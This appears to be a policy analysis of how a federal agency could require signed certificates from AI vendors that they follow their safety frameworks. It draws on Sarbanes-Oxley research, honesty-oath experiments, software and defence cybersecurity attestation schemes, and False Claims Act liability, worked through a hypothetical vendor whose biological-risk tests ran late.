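Rice and Weber's figure lets a buyer estimate how much a clean report should change its mind. Suppose an agency believes that one vendor in five has a material weakness in its release controls, such as a launch tool that one manager can override. Suppose also that one weak vendor in three admits the weakness, and that sound vendors always send clean reports.

Out of 100 vendors, 20 are weak. About 7 of them admit it and 13 send clean reports, as do all 80 sound vendors. The agency receives about 93 clean reports, 13 of them from weak vendors. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same result:

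P(weak | clean report) = (0.20 × 2/3) ÷ (0.20 × 2/3 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.133 ÷ 0.933 ≈ 14%

The clean report has lowered the chance of weak controls from 20% to 14%. That is a real improvement, but it probably shouldn't change any decision that the contracting officer would have made at 20%. The result depends mostly on how many weak vendors confess:

| Share of weak vendors that admit it | Chance that a vendor with a clean report is weak |
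|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One in three | 14% |
| One in two | 11% |
| Four in five | 5% |
| 19 in 20 | 1% |

A second clean report a year later would lower the 14% to 10% if the vendor had an independent one-in-three chance of reporting the override each year. But a vendor that overlooked or hid the override in the first year will probably do so again, so the true figure is likely to stay closer to 14%. A check by an outside reviewer would help more. If the agency sent a reviewer who found nine in ten of the weaknesses that vendors had not reported, a clean vendor report and a clean review together would lower the chance to under 2%. The auditors in Rice and Weber's sample did much worse, so the reviewer would need to test the launch tool instead of relying on the vendor's description of it.

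An admission of weakness is far more informative than a clean report. Under these assumptions, only weak vendors admit weaknesses, so an admission raises the chance that a vendor is weak from 20% to 100%. In practice, sound vendors will sometimes report a problem out of caution, which would make an admission a little less conclusive.

The 20% starting point is an illustration. If the agency thought half of all vendors had weak controls, a clean report would lower that estimate to 40%. The one-in-three rate is also uncertain for AI vendors. Rice and Weber warn that their results may not apply to companies whose weak controls never led to a restatement. Those companies may have reported their weaknesses less often because they were harder to notice, or more often because they were less embarrassing.

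### Honest companies fared worse

Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later studied what happened to the companies that did admit their weaknesses. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* summarises their study of 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Before restating, 134 had reported material weaknesses and 525 had not. When they restated, 314 of the 525 admitted that their controls had been weak. About 30% of the 448 companies that ever admitted a weakness did so in time to warn investors, which is close to the earlier figure.

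The companies that gave warning did no better afterwards and often did worse. The SEC was about 6% more likely to act against them, they were 5% to 10% more likely to face a class action, and their top managers were 15% to 26% more likely to leave. The pattern also held in cases with signs of intentional misreporting. The researchers suggest that an early admission made it hard for managers to claim later that they had not known about the problem.

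This study is the best evidence that a formal report makes it clearer whom to blame, but the blame fell on the wrong people. An executive who read it would learn that it is safer to report that controls are effective and express surprise later if they fail.

The study may overstate the penalty for reporting weaknesses, because it includes only companies that later restated their accounts. It leaves out companies that reported a weakness, fixed it and never published a wrong figure, and their managers may have benefited a good deal from speaking up. The study controls for the size and length of each misstatement and for the share-price reaction, but the companies that gave warning may still have had worse problems that these measures missed.

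The finding strengthens the case for AI contracts that give vendors credit for early notice and punish silence more heavily than an admission. Rice, Weber and Wu found no evidence that regulators had done this under section 404.

### Prosecutions under section 906

The Act's strongest deterrent is the criminal penalty for a false certificate under section 906. Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that many observers considered prosecuting individuals crucial to restoring investors' confidence. But prosecutors have seldom brought charges under section 906, and their first attempt to convict a chief executive under it failed.

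HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran rehabilitation hospitals, had inflated its earnings for years. In March 2003, two of its former executives, William Owens and Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to crimes that included breaking the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's certification rules. That autumn a grand jury indicted the founder and former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, on 85 counts. Prosecutors later cut the indictment to 58 counts, three of them for false certification under section 906. In June 2005 a jury acquitted him of all remaining counts.

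Former finance chiefs testified that Scrushy had known about the fraud, and his lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him. Although he had signed the certificates, prosecutors still had to prove what he knew, as they would have had to in a fraud case before the Act.

The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* drew a comparison with WorldCom, whose former chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had been convicted by a jury. A false-certification charge against him would probably have added just one more guilty count. The charge may therefore make little difference when the evidence that an executive knew the statements were false is very strong, because ordinary fraud law is usually enough, or when it is very weak, because a signature does not prove knowledge.

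In one of the few later cases, prosecutors alleged that the person named on a certificate filed by a company had never signed it and was not acting as finance chief. Because the alleged conduct was forgery, the case is little evidence of how courts would treat an officer who signed in good faith after careless checks.

The small number of prosecutions is unlikely to mean that the threat deters most executives from signing falsely, because two-thirds of the companies in Rice and Weber's sample failed to report weak controls while the penalties were in force. Some of those companies' executives did not know about the weaknesses. The threat of prison can't deter an honest mistake, but it might have made them look harder.

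Civil courts can hold executives liable even after criminal juries acquit them. In 2009 an Alabama judge ordered Scrushy to pay about $2.9 billion in a lawsuit that shareholders brought on HealthSouth's behalf. The shareholders did not have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and neither would an agency that sued in civil court over an AI vendor's false certificate.

### Does signing make people more honest?

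Signing might also appeal to the signer's conscience, even without a threat. GSA, which now issues the data clause for AI contracts, tested this on its own vendors. Companies that sell through its shared contracts report their own sales and pay a 0.75% fee on them, so they save money by reporting less. According to GSA's *Industrial Funding Fee Reports*, the agency randomly assigned 18,477 vendors in 2014 to the usual online form or to one that opened with a signature box that read "I promise that the information I am providing is true and accurate."

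The median vendor with the new form reported $445 more in sales (95% confidence interval $87 to $803), and GSA collected $1.59 million more in fees from that group in one quarter. The fee on $445 is $3.34, which would total only about $31,000 if half the vendors saw the new form. Most of the extra money must therefore have come from a small number of large vendors, and the summary gives no margin of error for the $1.59 million. GSA did not know the vendors' true sales, so it assumed that higher reports were more honest.

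GSA based the design partly on a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, who claimed that people report more honestly if they sign at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments with 161 people in total and from 13,488 customers of a car insurer who reported their mileage.

Kristal, Whillans and colleagues ran six new studies with 5,794 people and found no benefit from signing first (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, 2020). One repeated the original experiment with 1,235 people, enough to have a good chance of detecting even a very small effect. All five original researchers co-wrote the new paper.

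They also noticed that the insurer's two groups of customers had very different mileages before the experiment began. In 2021, Data Colada, a blog that examines research methods, published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Between the two readings, as many customers had supposedly driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500, and none had driven more than 50,000. People tend to round large numbers when they write them down, yet the second set of readings had no more round numbers than chance would produce. Data Colada could not tell from the data who had fabricated it. The journal retracted the paper that September (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, 2021). Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later challenged the paper's first laboratory experiment.

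This evidence does not settle whether signing is better than not signing. The discredited claim was about where the signature goes, and Kristal and colleagues say they lack the evidence to judge the broader question. They mention an experiment in Guatemala in which an extra signature prompt before a tax form did not increase tax collection.

Small studies comparing signing with not signing look encouraging. Dunaiev and Khadjavi (2021), in *Collective Honesty?*, paid 127 students for solving puzzles and let them report their own scores. Of the students reporting individually, 9 of 23 overstated their scores without a signature, compared with 2 of 20 who had signed a declaration. Among pairs reporting jointly, 7 of 21 overstated their scores without signing and 1 of 21 did so after signing. The result for pairs is relevant because Vendor A's certificate has two signers, who might each leave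 the checking to the other. Still, the differences would not have been statistically significant if two or three more people in the signing groups had cheated.

In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41% when future managers had the option of signing an oath to tell the truth, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Across the seven studies in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, oaths had a small effect overall, and in one study they made people less honest.

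The largest experiment is the most useful for drafting a certificate. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their income and paid a 35% tax on the amount they reported, with no penalty for lying. Ten oaths raised the share of tax paid by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no significant effect.

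The most effective honesty oath nearly halved tax evasion. *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) reports that this oath referred specifically to giving honest information about income from the sorting task. General statements such as "I am an honest person" did not work. According to IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*, the second most effective oath stated that misreporting income was forbidden. Two of the oaths, including the most effective one, worked better when people typed them out than when they ticked a box.

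An agency should therefore ask officers to sign "we finished the biological-risk tests for every release before that release" rather than "we are committed to the responsible development of AI", which almost any developer could sign. Vendor A's officers could not truthfully sign the statement about testing. It would also be better for officers to type out the missed commitments and their dates than to tick a box beside a prepared text.

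These experiments are limited because each participant knew the truth and was deciding whether to tell it. Vendor A's chief executive may not know that a manager overrode the launch tool, and an oath can't make signers disclose what they don't know. The participants were more like the release manager, who knew the release date and would sign a sub-certification. But they were risking only a few dollars, while a manager who confesses may be risking a career.

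### Naming the responsible person in advance

Holding someone responsible after a failure is easier if everyone agreed beforehand who it would be. Otherwise, the most visible person can get the blame. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared how companies just above and just below the threshold for exemption from part of the Sarbanes-Oxley rules responded to restatements. The two groups differed in how often they replaced the chief executive, whose link to the error was arguably indirect, but not in how often they replaced the finance chief, who was closer to the accounts and attracted less attention.

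Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Each senior manager gives the regulators a statement of his or her areas of responsibility. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulators can act against that manager personally, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms.

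The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, evaluated the regime in 2020. Most of the firms it surveyed said behaviour had improved, but their answers deserve some caution because they were replying to their own supervisor. The regime also applied to all banks from the same day, so there were no similar British banks outside it for comparison. Firms may well have clarified who was in charge of what, since they had to write it down, but the evaluation cannot show how many failures that prevented.

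Regulators have fined few people for breaking the regime's rules. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank properly managed the supplier running its new computer system. Many customers had lost access to their accounts after TSB moved them to that system in 2018.

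Abarca's case is a better guide for an AI contract than Scrushy's. The regulator had to prove only that he was responsible for the area and had done too little to check, not that he knew the system would fail. A vendor could give the agency a similar statement when it wins the contract, naming who is responsible for the tests, the release decision and the launch tool. If testing then finished late, the agency could ask the person responsible what they had done to make sure the tests were finished, even if that person had not known about the delay.

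## Signed attestations in federal contracting and liability for false ones

Federal agencies have asked suppliers to sign statements about their own conduct before. A 2022 policy, since dropped, required them for commercial software. Defence contractors still submit them for cybersecurity, though the government has paused part of that scheme. The main civil remedy for a false statement is the False Claims Act. It could cover a false certificate from Vendor A, but the agency would have to prove several things that are harder to prove for a late test than for a missing firewall.

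### The secure software form

In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, told them to use software only from producers that could attest to secure development practices. The memo, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (M-22-18), applied to software developed after its release and to older software once it had a major new version.

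The standard form followed in 2024. In CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), the producer attests to four groups of practices:

- It builds the software in secure environments, with logging, encryption and multi-factor authentication.
- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its source code and outside components trustworthy.
- It keeps records of where code and components came from.
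- It checks for vulnerabilities continuously and before each release.

The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company signs CISA's secure software development attestation form. Earlier drafts accepted only the chief executive or chief operating officer. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*, an industry coalition objected that this limit would burden large vendors with many products. Accepting other employees was practical, but it let a company choose a signer with legal authority and no power over software releases.

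Signers attest that "to the best of my knowledge" the producer "presently makes consistent use" of the practices. If the agency copied that wording for safety frameworks, Vendor A's chief executive could probably sign it in December without lying. The tests had finished in March, so "presently" would not be a problem, and five releases out of six might count as consistent use. A certificate for a safety framework therefore has to cover every release in a stated period.

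Other parts of the form are worth keeping. An attestation remains binding for future versions of the product until the producer tells agencies that its practices have changed, which the signer promises it will do. The form also includes a warning that wilfully giving false information may be a crime.

A vendor that could not sign could instead list the practices it could not attest to, describe how it was reducing the risk, and submit a plan for closing the gaps. At first, an agency could keep using the software if it found this documentation satisfactory. OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2023) added a requirement that the agency ask OMB for an extension and attach the plan. If the plan was unsatisfactory or the agency did not ask for an extension, it had to stop using the software. Under a similar rule, Vendor A could have admitted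 that it did not test before every release, pointed to its stricter filtering of biology questions, and promised a second approver by 31 March, without necessarily losing the contract.

The producer could instead submit an assessment by an approved outside assessor, and then nobody at the company had to sign. An agency buying AI shouldn't copy this option, because an assessor can describe what happened up to the end of the assessment, but the agency also wants someone at the vendor to answer for the next release.

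On 23 January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05) rescinded both memoranda. OMB called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of genuine investment in security. It also said the policy had ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs. Agencies may still use the form.

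In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner replied for SAFECode, an association of software makers, that its members had not found the form especially burdensome. Their main concern was that it covered only some of the practices in the underlying federal standard. One signed form had been enough for every agency, and agencies had a common baseline without using scarce experts to write their own. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster also expects agency-by-agency rules to create more uncertainty for vendors.

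The software makers argue fairly convincingly that the form is a burden, although companies with mature security teams had the least to fear from it. The criticism that it is "unproven" is harder to answer, since neither OMB nor Lipner gave figures on whether software became more secure. A certificate for AI safety frameworks would face the same criticism. An agency that adopts one should record from the start which certificates led it to question a vendor, hold back an update or change a contract.

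The requirement was also easy to remove because it rested on OMB memoranda. The previous administration had planned to write the collection of forms into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, but the Trump administration retracted that plan, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). A four-paragraph memorandum then ended the requirement. A vendor's promise in a signed contract would have outlasted the policy change, at least until the contract ended.

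### The defence cybersecurity score

Defence contractors often hold "controlled unclassified information", material such as engineering drawings that is sensitive but not secret. They must protect it by meeting 110 security requirements published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A contractor starts with a score of 110 and loses one, three or five points for most unmet requirements, depending on their importance, so the lowest possible score is −203.

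The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) makes that score a condition for winning contracts. The programme's rule, 32 CFR part 170, sets three levels, and Level 2 covers most companies that hold this kind of information. A contractor with all 110 points gets final status. One with at least 88 can get conditional status, but only if the gaps are mostly minor, and it has 180 days to close them. If it doesn't, the conditional status expires and the company cannot win new contracts that require Level 2.

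Each contractor also names an "affirming official", a senior person responsible for compliance. This official affirms that the company has implemented the requirements and will maintain them. The affirmation is due after each assessment, when the company closes its gaps, and every year between assessments.

The score and the affirmation are still in force, but much of the outside checking is on hold. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended the second phase, which would have required many contractors to hire an independent assessor from 10 November 2026. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) reported that self-assessments would stay. On 3 September the Pentagon told contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from their requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data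 Marking*. A task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

Cost was the main complaint. The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). MeriTalk reports that a five-person company received a quote of just under $200,000 to cover preparation for a Level 2 assessment, the assessor's fee and fixing any problems the assessment found.

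An AI buyer could borrow the idea of letting vendors close some gaps later but not others. But a 180-day grace period would be a mistake for Vendor A's tests. They were nine days late, so the vendor would have closed the gap 171 days before the deadline and kept its status throughout. A grace period suits a continuing duty, such as encrypting stored model weights, because the protection is useful even if it starts late, but it doesn't suit a promise to do one thing before another.

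Defence scores are also easier to compare than scores against safety frameworks, because every contractor is scored against the same 110 requirements, which no contractor wrote.

### What makes a false certificate unlawful

With outside assessments paused, the government depends heavily on contractors to score themselves honestly, and on the False Claims Act to punish those that don't. The Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money or knowingly uses a false statement material to such a claim.

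Suppose the agency pays Vendor A $500,000 a month and requires a certificate each January before deciding whether to extend the contract for another year. Vendor A never sent a notice about its March release. Its officers sign a one-sentence certificate, "Vendor A completed its biological-risk tests before every release," and the agency extends the contract.

The sentence is false, which is the first thing the agency needs to show. Its falsity would be less clear if the officers had written that Vendor A "completed biological-risk testing for every model". In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), a mental-health clinic had billed Massachusetts's Medicaid programme for counselling by staff who mostly lacked the required licences. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be false when it makes specific claims about a service and leaves out a violation that makes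 those claims misleading. Vendor A's vaguer sentence might count as false for the same reason. An invoice that gave only the model's name and the price would probably contain too little to mislead anyone, which is one practical reason to ask for a certificate.

The statement must also be connected to a payment. A certificate signed in January 2027 cannot have led the agency to pay its invoice for March 2026. It could have led the agency to extend the contract, so the invoices from the extension are the ones that could create liability. If the agency wants the Act to protect the payments it makes while a new model is untested, it needs a signed confirmation with each release.

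The False Claims Act covers people who knew a statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The government need not prove that they meant to defraud anyone. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), two pharmacy chains had reported their "usual and customary" prices to public health programmes without counting widespread discounts. A lower court had ruled for them because their reading of the phrase was objectively reasonable, whatever they had believed. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that knowledge depends on what the defendant thought and believed, not on what a reasonable person might have believed.

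This matters for frameworks written in loose language. Vendor A's lawyers might argue that "release" meant general availability and that the March launch was only a preview. That argument would not be a defence if the release manager had written on 4 March that the company was about to break its own rule. But if the head of safety had recorded the narrower reading before the launch and honestly believed it, Vendor A would have a good defence. This is another reason to require vendors to write down their interpretations early.

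The chief executive may have known nothing about the override. An officer who read the sub-certifications and had someone compare the dates would be hard to call reckless, but one who signed without asking questions might well have been reckless. Vendor A can be liable even if the chief executive is not. If the release manager signed a false sub-certification to get the report through, the manager's knowledge could be attributed to the company, though courts differ on how far to combine the knowledge of several employees.

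### Whether nine days would matter to a court

Materiality is probably the weakest part of the agency's case. The Act defines a material statement as one that has a natural tendency to influence payment or is capable of influencing it. In *Escobar*, the Court called the standard "demanding" and said that minor or insubstantial violations do not meet it. Courts look at whether the government made the requirement a condition of payment, whether it was central to the bargain, and how the government has treated similar violations before. Labeling the requirement a condition of payment in the contract helps show materiality but does not prove it.

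Vendor A would argue that the delay was short, that the model passed, and that the agency received a chat service that worked. It could add that the tests check whether a novice could get help with a biological weapon, a public danger that has little to do with an agency summarising documents. I think this is a serious argument if the contract merely mentions the framework. It is much weaker if the agency pays for tested models, requires notice of a missed test within 72 hours and reserves the right to stay on the previous version.

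The agency's conduct after it learns that the attestation was false could then decide the case. In *Escobar* the Court said that if the government pays a claim in full despite actual knowledge of the violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement is not material. This evidence is not conclusive, since an agency might keep paying because its staff depend on the system or because withholding money would itself breach the contract.

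| What happens | Vendor A's likely position under the False Claims Act |
|---|---|
| It sends a notice in March, and the January certificate lists the late tests | No false statement, though the late tests may still breach the contract |
| It hides the delay and signs the clean certificate; the agency learns after the extension year ends | Weakest position for Vendor A, if it knew and the tests were material |
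| It hides the delay; the agency learns in June and goes on paying without comment | Earlier invoices remain at risk, but Vendor A can argue that the agency never cared; later invoices are a poor basis for a claim |
| It hides the delay; the agency learns in June, demands a credit and reserves its rights in writing | Earlier invoices are a stronger basis for a claim than if the agency had stayed silent |
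| It sends a notice in March but signs the clean certificate anyway | The statement is false, but the agency already knew, so a claim would be difficult |

So payment after discovery does matter, but the contracting officer can limit the damage with a short letter sent with the next payment. The letter could say that the agency considers timely testing part of what it bought, is paying to keep the service running, and has not accepted the deviation. The officer should send a similar letter to other vendors with similar misses. Otherwise Vendor A will point to one that didn't receive a letter.

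### What Vendor A could owe

A company found liable owes three times the government's loss plus an inflation-adjusted penalty for each false claim, as the compliance firm Summit 7 (2025) explains. In 2025 the penalty was about $14,000 to $29,000 per claim, so twelve false monthly invoices would add roughly $170,000 to $340,000.

The loss is much harder to estimate. If the agency would have extended the contract anyway but demanded a refund for the nine days, it lost about $148,000, or $444,000 tripled. If it would not have extended, it could claim the whole year's $6 million, or $18 million tripled. Vendor A would answer that the agency received a useful service and lost nothing, which would leave only the penalties. The contract could narrow this dispute by fixing a price credit for each day a model runs without its required tests.

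Most cases settle before a court has to choose, usually for less than triple the government's loss. In the two cases below where that loss is public, the companies paid about double it.

### Cybersecurity settlements

LOGZONE, a defence contractor in Alabama, is the clearest example of a false score. It gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021. In February 2024 government assessors scored it at −170, according to National Law Review's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*. Some of its protections may have lapsed in those 28 months, but lapses would not easily explain a 280-point drop. LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, the Department of Justice announced in June 2026 in *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*.

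The aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million in the largest cybersecurity settlement so far, announced on 3 November 2026. The government's complaint concerned missing statements as much as false ones. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the companies allegedly sought payment from 2018 to 2024 while knowing they did not meet their contracts' security requirements. ILC Astrospace had allegedly filed no current assessment from November 2020, and ILC Dover's assessment allegedly did not comply with the rules.

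Consultants had told ILC in 2018 and again in 2024 that dozens of controls were missing, gaps that would have produced scores of −59 and 21. The government used these findings as evidence that the companies knew. That was fair, though it may make some executives wary of commissioning reviews. Executives who refuse to look can still be liable, because deliberate ignorance also counts as knowledge. ILC did not admit liability. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) notes that half of the payment was restitution.

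Honeywell Aerospace paid $2,042,518 in September 2026 over two networks that allegedly did not meet the same NIST requirements. About $973,000 of that was restitution, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Under The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative*. The government did not allege a breach in either the ILC or the Honeywell case, so Vendor A couldn't count on avoiding liability just because nobody had misused its untested model.

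Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, is probably the closest match to an AI developer because the allegations concerned its product. In July 2025 it paid $9.8 million over Justice Department allegations that it had sold agencies machines whose software had security vulnerabilities, and had falsely claimed that the software met recognised cybersecurity standards (Epstein Becker Green, *DOJ False Claims Act Priorities*, 2025).

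None of these cases involved a safety framework, and settlements do not set legal precedents. In fiscal year 2025, the Justice Department recovered more than $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements, less than 1% of the $6.8 billion it recovered under the Act.

### When the signer is liable too

All of the settlements above were with companies. The officer who signs can also face consequences personally, and the three main routes require different proof:

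| Route | What the government must show about the officer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Knew the certificate was false, avoided finding out, or was reckless about it | Personal liability for damages and penalties |
| Section 1001 of the federal criminal code | Knowingly and wilfully made a materially false statement, proved beyond reasonable doubt | A fine and up to five years in prison |
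| Debarment | Took part in the misconduct, knew of it or had reason to know | Exclusion from federal contracts, usually for up to three years |

Section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code covers false statements to a federal agency, whether or not a payment is involved. The statement need only be capable of influencing the agency, so an officer who signed a clean certificate after Vendor A had sent an honest notice might still have committed a crime, even though a civil claim would be difficult. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the officer knew, as at HealthSouth. Knowledge is easiest to prove for the steps that officers certify they took before signing, since they know whether they took them.

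Debarment has the lowest threshold and may cost a large developer the most. A company that earns billions could easily pay $18 million but would find it hard to replace every federal customer. Debarment is meant to protect the government rather than punish the company, so officials consider whether the company has fixed the problem. Vendor A's second approver would count in its favour. The threat is less credible when several agencies depend on the company's model and have no ready replacement.

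### Whether private people can keep suing

The False Claims Act's *qui tam* provisions let private people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any recovery. ILC's former director of cybersecurity, who said he had first raised concerns inside the company, will receive $2.35 million, about 18% of the settlement. In a smaller case, a former quality-control manager received $65,291, according to the Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. Vendor A's head of biological evaluation would be in a similar position.

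Arnold & Porter counts 17 settlements under the Justice Department's cybersecurity initiative since 2021, 11 of which began with a private suit. Johnson Controls' $5 million settlement on 13 November came from two more private suits (Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026)).

A federal judge in Florida ruled in *Zafirov* (2024) that these suits are unconstitutional because the people bringing them act as federal officers without a proper appointment. On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit appeals court unanimously rejected that reasoning. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that the case went back to the district court on two other questions: whether the suits give private people power that belongs to the president, and whether they interfere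 with the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out.

The defendants had until 30 November to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Defendants in at least two other cases have raised similar arguments on appeal (Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*). The law firm Seyfarth reads a 2023 decision as a sign that at least three Justices want to consider the question. For now, private suits can continue everywhere (Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*, 2026).

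If the Supreme Court eventually ended whistleblower suits, the government could still sue on its own, as it did with LOGZONE. But that case began because the Defense Department has assessors who visit contractors. No agency has a comparable team checking safety frameworks, so ending those suits would hurt AI buyers more than the Pentagon.

### Liability rewards vague promises

A vague framework already makes a vendor look better on paper. If officers were liable for false attestations, a vague framework would also be safer for those who sign. Vendor A's lawyers would notice this, and the next version of its framework might be vaguer.

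The defence cases avoid this problem because ILC could not edit the 110 requirements. An agency can similarly write a few commitments into the contract, such as finishing biological-risk tests before the agency gets access to a new model and supplying the dates. These would bind Vendor A even if it changed its framework. The agency can also favour clear frameworks when it chooses vendors, which gives them a reason to avoid vagueness before the contract begins.

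This is only a partial answer. California already fines large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so they have an incentive to word those frameworks vaguely, and a federal certificate would strengthen that incentive. A developer that knows the agency needs its model might also refuse the extra commitments.

### Resellers cannot vouch for someone else's model

A reseller cannot know when the developer's tests ended. Contractors raised the same objection to GSA's draft clause, which would have made them answerable for other companies' models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which runs AI platforms for agencies, called the assumption behind this requirement "fundamentally flawed and irrational". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that contractors "can only be responsible for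 matters within their control".

Nvidia, by contrast, said the draft would impose duties on publishers of open models, which anyone can download, even though those publishers may never receive government data or deal with the government. It said they could not meet those duties, so their models would drop out of federal contracting.

The contractors are right that when a reseller certifies a developer's framework, it is either guessing or repeating what the developer told it, so the certificate gives the agency no new information. The software form dealt with this by requiring a signature from the producer of the end product, not from the makers of its components. If that rule were applied to AI, a platform company might count as the producer and the model as a component, so the model's developer might not have to sign.

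Splitting the certificate would be better. The developer's officers would sign for adherence to the framework. The reseller would sign only for what it controls: which model version it supplied, when it received any deviation notice, and that it passed on the developer's certificate unchanged. The False Claims Act also covers anyone who *causes* a false claim, so a developer whose false certificate reached the agency through a reseller could be liable even without a federal contract. The reseller would need an agreement with the developer to obtain the certificate, and a small reseller may lack the bargaining power to secure that agreement.

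Nobody can honestly certify adherence for an open model whose publisher won't sign an attestation. The agency would have to record this and rely on its own tests or an outside evaluator's.

### Suppliers may leave

Several companies told GSA that its terms might lead them to seek federal business outside its contracts. Vendors could avoid a certificate in the same way if only one purchasing channel required it. In defence, a machining company's co-owner told Congress in November that the already thin supply chain might lose suppliers unable to meet the security requirements, MeriTalk reports.

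It is hard to tell how many companies would leave defence work. Redspin, which assesses contractors for CMMC, found that 78.2% of those it surveyed were continuing towards certification or already had it, even after the pause (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Redspin has a commercial interest in that result, and many respondents had already spent the money. The survey also missed any company that had given up on defence work before the summer.

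A framework certificate should cost a leading AI developer far less, relative to its size, than a CMMC assessment costs a five-person firm. CISA estimated that its software attestation form took 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, not counting the security work behind it. A register of 40 commitments would take longer, but a developer covered by California's law must already follow its framework and needs most of the same records to check whether it has. Small companies that only resell models would have to certify three facts.

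The personal risk may deter executives more than the paperwork does. Section 1001 does not allow prison for a mistaken date, but their lawyers will worry about it. The contract can make this clear by stating that an officer who took the listed steps and promptly corrects an honest error has not made a false certificate. That clause cannot bind prosecutors, but it would be useful evidence of what the agency understood the signature to mean.

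## Which report formats a government buyer can act on

Even an accurate, properly signed report is useless to the agency if it arrives after the decision it bears on or omits a date the contracting officer needs. To work out what to ask Vendor A for, the agency should list the decisions it has to make and then identify the facts each one requires.

### What each decision needs

Suppose again that the agency pays Vendor A $500,000 a month and that the contract expires on 31 March 2027 unless the agency exercises its option for another year. The last column uses the dates of the 2026 release.

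| Decision | Facts the agency needs | Latest useful date |
|---|---|---|
| Award the contract | Which commitments the vendor offers, in which framework version; how it and its rivals did on the same checks | Before the agency scores the offers |
| Restrict a use | The product and version; which tests are unfinished; whether the old version still runs | 4 March, and certainly before 13 March |
| Withhold payment | The days affected; the part of the contract they fall under; a clause that allows withholding | Before the agency pays the March invoice |
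| Demand a cure | The term broken; what would put it right; whether the vendor has already done it | 13 March for the tests, 31 March for the launch tool |
| Exercise the option | Every deviation in the year; whether the fixes held; what a replacement would cost | 30 January 2027 |
| Terminate | A breach that the vendor failed or refused to correct; a replacement that works | Before the agency starts moving to the replacement |
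| Refer for investigation | The exact statement, who made it, and the record that contradicts it | As soon as the two conflict |

The harder a decision is to undo, the more proof the agency needs. Going back to the previous version is easy, and an agency buying under GSA's clause can do it on suspicion. Will reports that the clause lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with performance problems. For that decision the programme office needs a product name and a date, but doesn't yet need the cause. Nobody has to terminate a contract within nine days, but an officer who does will have to show that the vendor breached it, had a chance to correct the breach and failed to, and Vendor A's lawyers will contest each point.

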